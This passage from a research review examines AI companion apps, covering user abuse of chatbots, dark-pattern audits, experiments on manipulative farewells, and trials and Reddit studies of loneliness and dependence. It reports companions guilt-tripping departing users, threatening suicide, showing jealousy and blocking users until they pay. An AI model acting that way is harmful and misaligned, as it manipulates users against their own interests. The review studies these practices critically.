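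Researchers would measure how participants treat people before the trial and for several months afterwards. They could ask participants' partners or housemates, and they could have each participant work with a stranger while raters who don't know which group the participant is in score what the participant says. A shorter experiment would provoke mild anger in volunteers and randomly assign them to insult a chatbot, talk to it neutrally or sit quietly. The last two groups would provide comparisons that the emails to Jamie lacked.

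| Account | Before the trial | When the app stops accepting abuse | Angry volunteers who insult a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Abusers may or may not be harsher with people | They become less harsh over months | Harsher than the other groups, if one session is enough |
| Release | No clear prediction | They become harsher | Gentler than the other groups |
| Selection | Abusers are harsher | No change | No difference |
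| Separation | No difference | No change | No difference |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 15.7 ÷ *d*² people in each. For a small effect of 0.1, the long trial would need 1,570 abusive users for each of the three versions of the app, or 4,710 in total. If one user in a hundred were regularly abusive, the team would have to screen about 471,000 people to find them.

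Only a large company such as Chai could easily recruit that many, but academics have also run long randomised trials. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, compared text and voice versions of a chatbot.

### Moral arguments about abusing a machine

Some people think that abusing a chatbot is wrong whatever such a trial finds. They often cite Immanuel Kant, who held that people have no duties to animals themselves but that a man who is cruel to his dog damages the sympathy he needs in dealing with other people. The comparison with animals has some support, since Manoli and Pauketat cite research in which children extended their moral concern for living dogs to a robot dog.

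*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) discusses the modern version of Kant's argument as the "risk of depravity", the worry that treating AI inhumanely will make people inhumane. It points out that this claim about behaviour carrying over from AI to people needs evidence. Kant's argument therefore depends more on the trial than it seems to. But the trial might miss one possibility the argument raises, that a person's sympathy could weaken before anyone else notices a change in their behaviour.

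On one view, enjoying someone's humiliation is a bad character trait even if the victim is imaginary and no one is harmed later. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) found that 20 of 24 participants disapproved of people being rude to robots, even rude ones. But their main reason was the effect on other people and on the rude person, which means many were judging the rudeness by its consequences. Half the participants also thought it was somewhat understandable.

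The usual reply is that pretending to be cruel differs from being cruel. An actor can play a torturer, and a novelist can write one, without having a flaw of character. This seems right for users who enjoy the drama or the absurd things a chatbot says when provoked. It is less convincing for someone who enjoys a companion's apparent pain and would lose interest if it stopped seeming hurt.

The abuse of female characters raises a further objection. Lima and Morisseau doubt that carry-over is common, but they argue that a submissive reply from a female assistant conveys an idea of how women respond to abuse. Users may take that reply as normal, even though a developer chose it. Lima and Morisseau are more concerned about insults that other people can hear, since listeners may not know whether the speaker is joking or expressing an attitude the group shares. By this argument, the company that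 writes the replies is more clearly at fault than the private user, who has no audience.

Lima and Morisseau also warn that equating an insult to Alexa with harassing a woman can belittle what women go through. In 2019 the account of Miquela, a computer-generated influencer, posted a video about sexual harassment the character had supposedly experienced, and many viewers found it exploitative.

Finally, abuse might harm the system itself. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end a rare subset of persistently abusive conversations. It described this as a precaution, since it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any welfare to protect. Before releasing Opus 4, it let Eleos AI Research, an organisation concerned with the possible moral status of AI, assess the model's welfare and preferences. The tests by Guey and colleagues examined only the text the models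 wrote, so the zeros for Claude don't show how it uses its ability to end conversations.

The argument for letting chatbots end abusive conversations is that it has little downside and could prevent a great deal of suffering if the models have feelings. Sceptics can reply that a model trained on human writing will express distress whether or not it feels anything. By the same reasoning, a companion's cheerful acceptance of abuse is no evidence that it is content. The feature also does little to stop users from forming bad habits, because they can immediately start another conversation.

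Such precautions can also cause harm. Knox and colleagues warn that users who believe a companion can suffer may feel guilt and grief, or refuse to shut down a system they know to be dangerous. They recommend that companions by default avoid expressing fear or pain. A companion that follows this advice can still set limits on abuse, because it can refuse to continue a conversation without saying that it is hurt.

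## Tests of features that keep users talking

Many companion apps have their characters express hurt or longing when a user tries to leave, the opposite of what Knox and colleagues recommend. Critics suspect that this feature and several others drive compulsive use. The evidence about some of these features is stronger than the evidence about abuse, because experimenters can switch the features on and off.

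### How the features work

Replika has most of the features suspected of keeping users talking. *Playing Games with My Heart*, which tested Replika and four other apps in November 2025, describes many of these features in detail.

The simplest such feature is constant availability. Unlike a friend, who has to sleep and work, a Replika answers at any hour, so a conversation has no natural end. Julian De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, argues that instant access, steady affirmation and a low risk of rejection make companions unusually easy to become attached to, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. In one study the article describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below the people in their lives.

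Agreeing with users helps keep them talking because it gives them little reason to leave annoyed. Memory makes quitting harder, since someone who has spent months telling a Replika about a divorce would have to start again with another app. Replika also keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Some entries seem to nudge the user towards particular topics and more personal disclosures.

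Displays of need put the user in the role of looking after the companion. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if neglected. Children and adults cared for it even though they knew it wasn't alive. When a tester told Replika they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it asked, "what's making you want to cancel our chats?" Displays of jealousy put similar pressure on the user. Linky, another of the five apps, has a category for "yandere" characters, whose love is possessive and sometimes violent.

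All five apps encouraged users to return regularly, some with rewards and others with notifications or a character who expressed worry about the user's absence. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

Several features come from mobile games. Replika gives users in-app currency the first time they open it each day. This is gentler than a streak, a count of consecutive days that resets to zero when the user misses one. Replika also has levels that track the user's "relationship" with the character. Certain actions raise the level, which unlocks new features. Unpredictable rewards keep people playing, as slot machines do, because the next attempt might win. Linky has slot-machine games and sells random draws of cards. Ordinary chat also rewards users unpredictably, though the effect is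 weaker, because a touching reply can follow several dull ones.

A paywall is most persuasive when the user already wants what is behind it. Paradot told a tester that it was creating memories, then showed a subscription offer when the tester clicked to see them. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion responds warmly when the user buys something for it.

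Experiments have tested displays of need, friendliness, memory and voice. None of the trials discussed below varied levels, daily rewards, notifications or paywalls. The case against those features relies on audits and comparisons with games and gambling.

### Counting dark patterns in five apps

A dark pattern is a design that steers users into acting for the company's benefit and against their own interests. *Playing Games with My Heart* counted dark patterns in five apps, chosen from more than 130 because they had the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise their companion. One researcher followed a script through each app while recording the screen. The script covered signing up, using the free features, subscribing and cancelling, with breaks of 4 and 25 hours to see what the app would send. Two researchers independently reviewed each app's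 recordings of everything after sign-up, then compared notes.

| App | Unclear, missing or misleading information | Choices arranged to steer the user | Other dark patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

It is hard to tell from the totals which app is worst. Each dark pattern counts once, whether it is a large "subscribe" button next to a small "X" or a feature that might keep someone playing all night. Reviewers can also find more dark patterns in an app with more screens. Many of the 276 cases concern money rather than time, such as vague descriptions of what a subscription includes, and a user can overpay for Replika without using it compulsively.

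The reviewers disagreed about 23 of the 276 cases, usually over when an ordinary sales technique becomes manipulative. That is respectable agreement for such a subjective judgement. The audit is good evidence that these features are common in popular apps, but the team did not study how users responded to them.

The apps responded very differently to the tester's message about deleting the app. Nomi's character begged the tester not to go and said it would miss them "deeply". HiWaifu's character walked away after a slightly guilt-inducing message, while Paradot sent a picture of its character looking blank. One reply per app isn't enough to show how each app usually responds.

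### What 1,200 goodbyes revealed

De Freitas and colleagues ran a larger test of how apps respond to goodbyes. They held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. Five were companion apps, and the sixth, Flourish, was a mental wellness app. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's reply.

The share of replies that used emotional manipulation was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish had none. The replies came after only four exchanges, so the manipulation seems to be the apps' default behaviour rather than something that develops in a long relationship.

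The widely quoted figure of 37.4% is the average for the five companion apps, or 374 of 1,000 replies. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%, so the study's 2025 abstract is wrong to imply that 37% of all 1,200 replies were manipulative. Later summaries of the same audit give rounder numbers, "over one-third" in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, and nearly 40% in Karpas. The abstract also calls the farewells "real", but the researchers wrote them. In a preliminary study of real users on three apps, nearly a quarter said goodbye before leaving, so most people may give the app no farewell to respond to.

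The figures for individual apps fit poorly with the idea that engagement training causes these replies. Chai, which has published more than its rivals about training chatbots to prolong conversations, had the lowest rate of the five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, so those rates partly reflect how users had written those characters. Some of the pleading may also just be imitation of love stories in the models' training data.

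### Whether manipulative goodbyes work

In the first of three preregistered experiments, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The software then told them to send a farewell from a short list. Jessie replied with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative ones, assigned at random. Participants could then stop or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

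The table shows the results, how often each tactic appeared in the audit, and how a separate group of people reacted to each one. The audit percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after goodbye | Seconds spent after goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
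| Neutral goodbye | n/a | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: complains of not getting an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
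| Ignores the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The headline claim that manipulation increased activity "up to 14x" comes from the message counts for replies that appealed to fear of missing out. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after those replies and 0.23 after neutral ones. That is nearly 16 times as many, so the 14 probably refers to the increase over the neutral group (3.37 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 14.7). Time rose only sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. The message multiple is large mostly because people did so little after a neutral goodbye.

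Some of the extra activity was people trying again to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant was polite. After Jessie grabbed one person by the arm, that person offered to come back after eight in the evening. Others were less accommodating, and one responded to Jessie's pleading by telling the chatbot that it was about to stop existing.

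De Freitas and colleagues attribute the effect to curiosity and anger, depending on the tactic. The fear-of-missing-out tactic made people curious, and every participant in that group whose conversation the team read showed curiosity, for example by asking what Jessie wanted to say. Across all five tactics, anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words but not why they stayed longer, which suggests short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because participants rated their feelings only after they had finished chatting. Someone who had stayed for five minutes might infer that they had been curious.

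A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the fear-of-missing-out tactic again after either five or fifteen minutes of conversation. It worked equally well after both lengths of time. It also raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left enjoyment roughly unchanged. Because people stayed longer without enjoying themselves more, the tactic is harder to defend as giving users what they want.

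In the third experiment, another 1,137 people read one of the goodbye exchanges from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, to criticise it to others and to hold the company liable. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect did worst on every measure. Replies that appealed to fear of missing out did no worse than a neutral goodbye, although they had kept people talking the longest. A company that cared only about revenue would choose that tactic, but it made up a small share of the manipulative replies in the audit, which is another reason to doubt that the companies had carefully optimised those replies.

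De Freitas told Karpas that people are bad at noticing when an app manipulates them in this way. But participants in the third experiment rated every tactic as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, including fear of missing out, which didn't make them want to leave. According to the HBS AI Institute, curiosity has less effect on people who see the message as an attempt to manipulate them, so warning users about the tactic might help.

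These results don't show that manipulative goodbyes cause addiction. People who are leaving a conversation will usually wait to hear "one more thing" from anyone. The participants were paid, didn't already know Jessie, and said goodbye because the instructions told them to. Nobody followed them beyond one session to see whether they had trouble cutting down. For someone who says goodbye to a companion every night, an extra minute and a half of chat is a plausible early step towards compulsive use, but testing this would take months.

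### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Trials that last several weeks come closer to testing for dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The team worked with researchers at the company and asked 981 people to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice. They then divided these three groups into nine by randomly assigning a type of conversation: personal topics, such as what the person was grateful for, impersonal ones, such as history and technology, or anything the person liked.

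Participants assigned the expressive voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. This sound randomised result shows that a warmer voice increases use, though by less than two minutes a day.

After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than the text group. Compared with people who chose their own topics, those given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent. The differences appear tiny. The loneliness coefficients were 0.03 or 0.04 on a 1-to-4 scale, and the largest dependence coefficient was 0.11 on a 1-to-5 scale.

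Adjusting for time also weakens the comparison between voice and text. Six minutes a day is typical for people assigned the expressive voice but unusually high for people assigned text, so the adjustment compares average voice users with enthusiastic text users, who might have been more dependent anyway. Comparing the randomised groups without adjusting for time would have avoided this problem.

Average loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, and so did the time people spent socialising. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the study had no group without a chatbot.

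People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and this result drew the most attention. It is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers did not assign how long people used ChatGPT. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. Someone whose partner left in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and also be lonelier by the fourth. To test whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of daily use, such as five minutes or an hour.

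Participants in the trial also had limited exposure to AI companionship. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion app. Those who had used one finished with somewhat higher dependence, possibly because the apps encourage dependence or because people prone to it seek them out.

### Models that try to form a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tries to befriend its user. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, that pushes those numbers towards replies with humour,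 simulated emotion, personal disclosures and signs of investment in the user. At each step they changed the model's internal state *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*,

where *v* is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. At λ = 1 the chatbot sought a relationship as strongly as the design allowed, at 0 it was unchanged, and at −1 it was cold and formal. A system prompt could have produced similar behaviour, but users can sometimes talk a model out of its instructions, and a prompt is hard to adjust by half.

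The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots with one of five strengths of relationship-seeking (λ). They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The trial also randomly assigned whether they discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats. The table compares people whose chatbots sought a relationship (λ above 0) with those whose chatbots avoided one (λ below 0).

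| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| How helpful the chatbot was | No clear difference |
| Choosing to say goodbye at the end of the study | No clear difference |
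| Emotional health | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Loneliness and social connection | No clear difference (0.04 standard deviations) |

The trial was large enough to make its two null results for health informative. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average benefit or harm from a friendlier chatbot over a month.

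The appeal of friendly chatbots also faded. They were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because people came to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, particularly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking something and wanting it, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

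The researchers classified people by how their liking and wanting changed over the month and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. When the conversations are also emotional, they estimate one more in every 11. They call the pattern a signal of dependency, but it doesn't establish that someone is dependent. A person could fit it by feeling somewhat sadder about the end of the study and somewhat more bored with the chats, yet have no trouble giving them up.

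Attachment peaked at a friendliness setting of around λ = 0.5 and was lower at full strength, where the chatbot may have seemed fake or overbearing. The median model released in 2025 scored the equivalent of λ = 0.28, and models had been getting friendlier since 2023. A company that tunes its chatbot on first impressions would tend to choose a friendly version, because friendly chatbots have their greatest advantage early on.

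Participants easily noticed whether their chatbot remembered them, but memory mostly made no difference to their attachment or wellbeing. It did make the chatbot seem more like a friend. Friendly models seemed more personal even when they remembered nothing. The test lasted four weeks, which may be too short, since a companion's memories could become more valuable over years.

In the British trial, emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones, whereas Fang and colleagues found in the ChatGPT trial that personal topics slightly reduced dependence. Both results can be right because the comparison groups differed. People in the ChatGPT trial's comparison group chose their own topics, and many may have talked about personal matters anyway. Those who talked about politics in the British trial had less opportunity to seek comfort from the chatbot.

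The conclusion that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit" to psychosocial health needs a qualification. Both main groups used AI, so Kirk and colleagues compared them with 1,506 people in a separate trial who had only one conversation, at the start of the month. People who discussed politics daily ended the month with slightly better emotional health than that group, while those who discussed their feelings did not. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the apparent benefit of talking about politics may not be real. Within the main trial, where assignment was random, emotional conversations led to marginally worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations.

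### Companions compared with doing something else

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika every day for three weeks or to play word games. Because the word-game group had no companion, the trial can test whether having one is better or worse than having none. It is the only one of these longer trials to use a commercial companion app.

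De Freitas summarises the results in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Among the 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This counts against the view that companions are addictive by nature, though participants may have found Replika easy to drop because they hadn't chosen it themselves.

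Participants who wanted social connection tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with people. These findings are correlational. With only about 90 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

Shorter experiments have had more encouraging results. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when people felt heard. It also cites structured mental health programmes in which chatbots reduced anxiety and improved wellbeing, with larger benefits for people who were lonelier or had less support. Those programmes' benefits may not extend to companion apps, because planned exercises are quite different from an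 open-ended romance with a character.

The British trial also found that relationship-seeking models left people in a better mood right after a conversation than relationship-avoiding ones did, by 2.5 points out of 100, though this benefit shrank over the month. A companion might therefore comfort someone on a bad evening without making them less lonely by the end of the month. That comfort could still be worth having for a person with nobody else to talk to.

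*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared 306 people assigned to give up AI for two weeks with 319 who did not. Loneliness fell more among those who gave up AI (coefficient −0.099, *p* = 0.028), and they interacted more with other people.

This is some of the best evidence that AI use can displace human company, but it covers all uses of AI, including work. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet may ask a colleague, which counts as social contact but has nothing to do with AI companions. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have made an effort to see friends as a result. A third group that gave up another app, such as a game or a social network, would show whether the benefit comes from quitting AI or from spending less time on a screen.

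## Surveys and interviews on compulsive use

The randomised trials recruited few heavy users of companions, so most of what researchers know about people who have trouble stopping comes from surveys, interviews and their online posts.

### How many people use companions

National surveys give very different rates of companion use, largely because they measure different things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a representative survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) cites another national survey, in which 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports newer figures from Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, showing that nearly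 half of 9 to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. That figure combines companion use with ordinary chatbot use, such as asking ChatGPT about fractions.

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people around the world in 2026. According to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 33% said they had an AI companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Only about 7% lacked such a friendship, so even if all of them had a companion, nearly four in five of the young people with companions would also have a strong in-person friendship.

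Daily use is much rarer among adults. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults before their trial of friendly and cold chatbots. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Far more used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT than products designed for companionship. Romantic use may be more common among young Americans. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites a survey of 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

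None of these figures measures how many people want to cut down and can't. A British survey of 750 people, published by the Bennett School (2025), came a little closer. Nearly one in 20 said they relied on AI for emotional support, but someone might say that because they couldn't stop using a chatbot or because it had helped them through a bad month.

Questions about preferring AI to people have a similar weakness, because many people would also say that they sometimes prefer a book to company. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 British teenagers who already used AI companions. Of these, 32% found talking to companions more satisfying than talking to friends, and 44% found it less satisfying. In the Bennett School survey, 2% had chosen to spend time with a companion instead of a real person. That is about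 15 people, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 3%.

### Three kinds of chatbot addiction

For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, researchers searched Reddit for posts and comments about chatbot addiction written between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and April 2025. Three people read the results and kept 334 entries, from 14 forums, in which users described their own addiction. The researchers think people get hooked because a chatbot gives them exactly what they want, on any subject, for almost no effort, and they call this the "genie" phenomenon.

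The team sorted 224 of the entries into three types. The percentages in the table cover only entries that mentioned at least one symptom, and the last type had nine such entries.

| | Escapist role-play | Pseudosocial companion | Epistemic rabbit hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 125 | 86 | 13 |
| What the user is hooked on | Stories with invented or favourite characters | A close, often romantic bond with the chatbot | Asking one question after another |
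| Features that seem to contribute | Custom characters, many chats at once | Constant agreement, displays of emotion | Instant answers |
| Common background | Compulsive daydreaming | Loneliness | None identified |
| Preoccupied with the chatbot | 66% | 47% | 44% |
| Use conflicts with the rest of life | 34% | 33% | 67% |
| Trouble managing emotions | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| Tried to cut down and failed | 23% | 22% | 0% |

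Role-play was the most common type of chatbot addiction, although most research has concentrated on companionship. One role-player spent whole days writing prompts and reading about their characters, and their schoolwork suffered. A user can love a character and also write it into long stories, so the coders had to decide whether companionship or role-play mattered more in each entry.

Some entries connect compulsive use with abuse. In three, users said they relied on a chatbot because it couldn't be hurt, so they could say things to it that would harm a person. Another user reinstalled an app in a doctor's waiting room to find a character who would torture them. They enjoyed the 25-minute scene, then felt guilty and sick and deleted the app again.

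Symptoms were reported less often than the percentages suggest. Of all 334 entries, 137 mentioned none, and only 45 (13%) described failing to cut down. The other writers may also have had trouble stopping, since a short comment can leave out a lot. But many people in the study called themselves addicted without describing the signs a clinician would look for.

The researchers also compared ways of quitting, using 79 entries that rated a method. Simply trying to break the habit, often by deleting the app or account, helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Character.AI made this harder by warning departing users that they would lose "the love that we shared". Replacing the chatbot with hobbies and alternatives such as drawing, gaming or writing stories without AI helped more often, in 18 of 19 cases, mainly among role-players.

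Spending more time with other people helped all four companion users who rated it and none of the three role-players. If it worked equally well for both groups, a split this clean would occur by chance about once in 35 times. However, the researchers compared many strategies and types of user, so one such split is not very surprising. People who have recovered may also be more eager to share advice than people who have given up trying. The strategies that helped are reasonable suggestions for someone who wants to quit, but nobody has tested them as treatments.

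### Which companions go with which signs

Agarwal and colleagues used a much larger set of Reddit posts to study whether the companion's role matters. A language model extracted 8,207 exchanges between users and companions from 248,830 posts and classified each companion's role, such as friend (36%), romantic partner (31%) or coach (13%). The model then checked each exchange for the six signs of addiction.

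Using the chatbot to change one's mood was the most common sign of compulsive use for every chatbot role. Preoccupation was more common with soulmates (32%) and romantic partners (29%). Disruption to daily life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), which warn users against harmful behaviour.

One explanation is that people depend on a coach for decisions and neglect other sources of help. Another is that people discuss their jobs, goals and relationships with a coach, so their posts mention more problems in daily life, whatever caused them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The soulmate figures also come from only about 144 exchanges.

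The model seems to have applied the label of addiction very readily. One user wrote that they had sent their companion a picture of a burrito and were blushing and distracted at work. The model labeled this as mood modification and preoccupation, two signs of addiction, and recorded the distraction as a harm. By the same standard, someone who is blushing and distracted at work after a flirtatious text from a new boyfriend is showing signs of addiction. In total, the model listed 10,852 harms, more than one per exchange, in posts from forums where many people are fond of their companions.

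Agarwal and colleagues checked the model against human readers, who agreed with the addiction signs it identified 80% of the time in a sample of 40 exchanges. But the readers were judging whether the text fitted a category, and a happy afternoon can fit "mood modification", so the percentages are not rates of addiction. The differences between roles are still worth following up in interviews.

### What makes it hard to leave

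For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. They recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and contacted some people who had posted about their relationships. Thirteen participants also shared parts of their chats, so the researchers could read what the companions had written instead of relying on participants' memory. Ten of the relationships were continuing and six had ended.

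One 21-year-old woman had a relationship with a Character.AI character that another user had based on someone in a novel. He behaved like a gentleman at first, but later called her an idiot and told her to change out of a dress before a party. When she tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships.

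Other companions were jealous or needy. One woman began calling her human boyfriend her "boy best friend" because her companion reacted badly to the truth. When she visited her boyfriend in another city, the companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. Another participant's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she swore that she did. A third said her AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages and led to a demand for payment.

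Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit people's urge to look after a relationship to benefit the product. The payment demand fits this definition well, because the company set the message limit and profits when a quarrel exceeds it. The suicide threat fits less well, because the character in the novel had a mental illness and the model may have been playing him as written. Chat excerpts also can't show whether a companion that clung to its user was designed to do so, and several participants were dating ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, which their makers don't sell mainly as romantic partners.

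The interviews add evidence from users who had known their chatbots for months, while participants in the experiment with scripted goodbyes had known theirs for fifteen minutes at most. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. A man who wanted to leave Kindroid kept going back because his companions' moving faces seemed alive. However, only one of the 16 described a suicide threat, and people who post about their AI relationships probably have more dramatic stories than those who don't.

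### Before and after Replika

A quasi-experiment, unlike a one-off survey, can help show whether loneliness came before or after companion use. It follows people from before they start using a companion and compares them with similar people who don't. Researchers don't assign people to either group, so the method works only if the comparison group shows what would have happened to the users without the companion.

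Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a study for CHI 2026, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. They identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and treated each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the start of use. They collected everything that person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after, and used software to estimate how much of it showed signs of loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and other problems.

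The comparison groups were people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and Reddit users who did neither. A statistical model estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, given their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress. The team compared people with similar scores, which left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,600 and 6,800 people in each comparison group. It then calculated a "difference in differences":

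effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before).

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a gloomy winter. It also removes fixed differences between the groups, for example if Replika users were always shyer.

After the start date, Replika users' posts showed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts relative to each of the other groups. The table gives the average change within each group, on the study's own scale.

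| Sign of distress in posts | Replika users | Chatbot users | Voice-assistant users | Other Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.43 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +0.12 | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Depression | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.18 | −0.04 |

Loneliness barely changed among Replika users. The gap between them and the three comparison groups opened because loneliness fell in all three, which the matching might explain. The ordinary Reddit users who resembled lonely Replika users may have been going through an unusually bad year, and people tend to recover from those. Replika may have kept its users lonely, or their loneliness may have been more lasting to begin with. The result for suicidal thoughts is more worrying, because signs of them rose among Replika users while falling in the other groups. In the regression, the relative increase was between 0.6 and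 1.4 percentage points.

The method can't correct for events that affect one group around the time its members start using the app. One man whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost his partner and chose a celebrity character who resembled her. A bereavement like his could lead someone both to try a companion and to write sadder posts. The start date is also uncertain, because people may use Replika for months before they mention it on Reddit.

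Some of the distress may also have come from losing a companion when the app changed, rather than from using one. The team found its Replika users through posts from January 2023 onwards, and Replika removed erotic role-play that February. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites research that found more sadness and worsening mental health on Reddit after updates to companions, especially among people who felt they had lost someone close.

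Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 American users, many of whom valued having somewhere to talk without being judged. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, argues in HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that easy support makes human relationships seem more demanding, so people eventually stop reaching out. That is plausible, but the Reddit data provide little direct evidence for it, since Replika users' language became more focused on other people (or possibly on their Replikas). The three-week randomised trial of Replika found no overall effect on loneliness, but it was much shorter and smaller than Yuan and colleagues' study, so the results don't contradict each other.

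### Is it really addiction?

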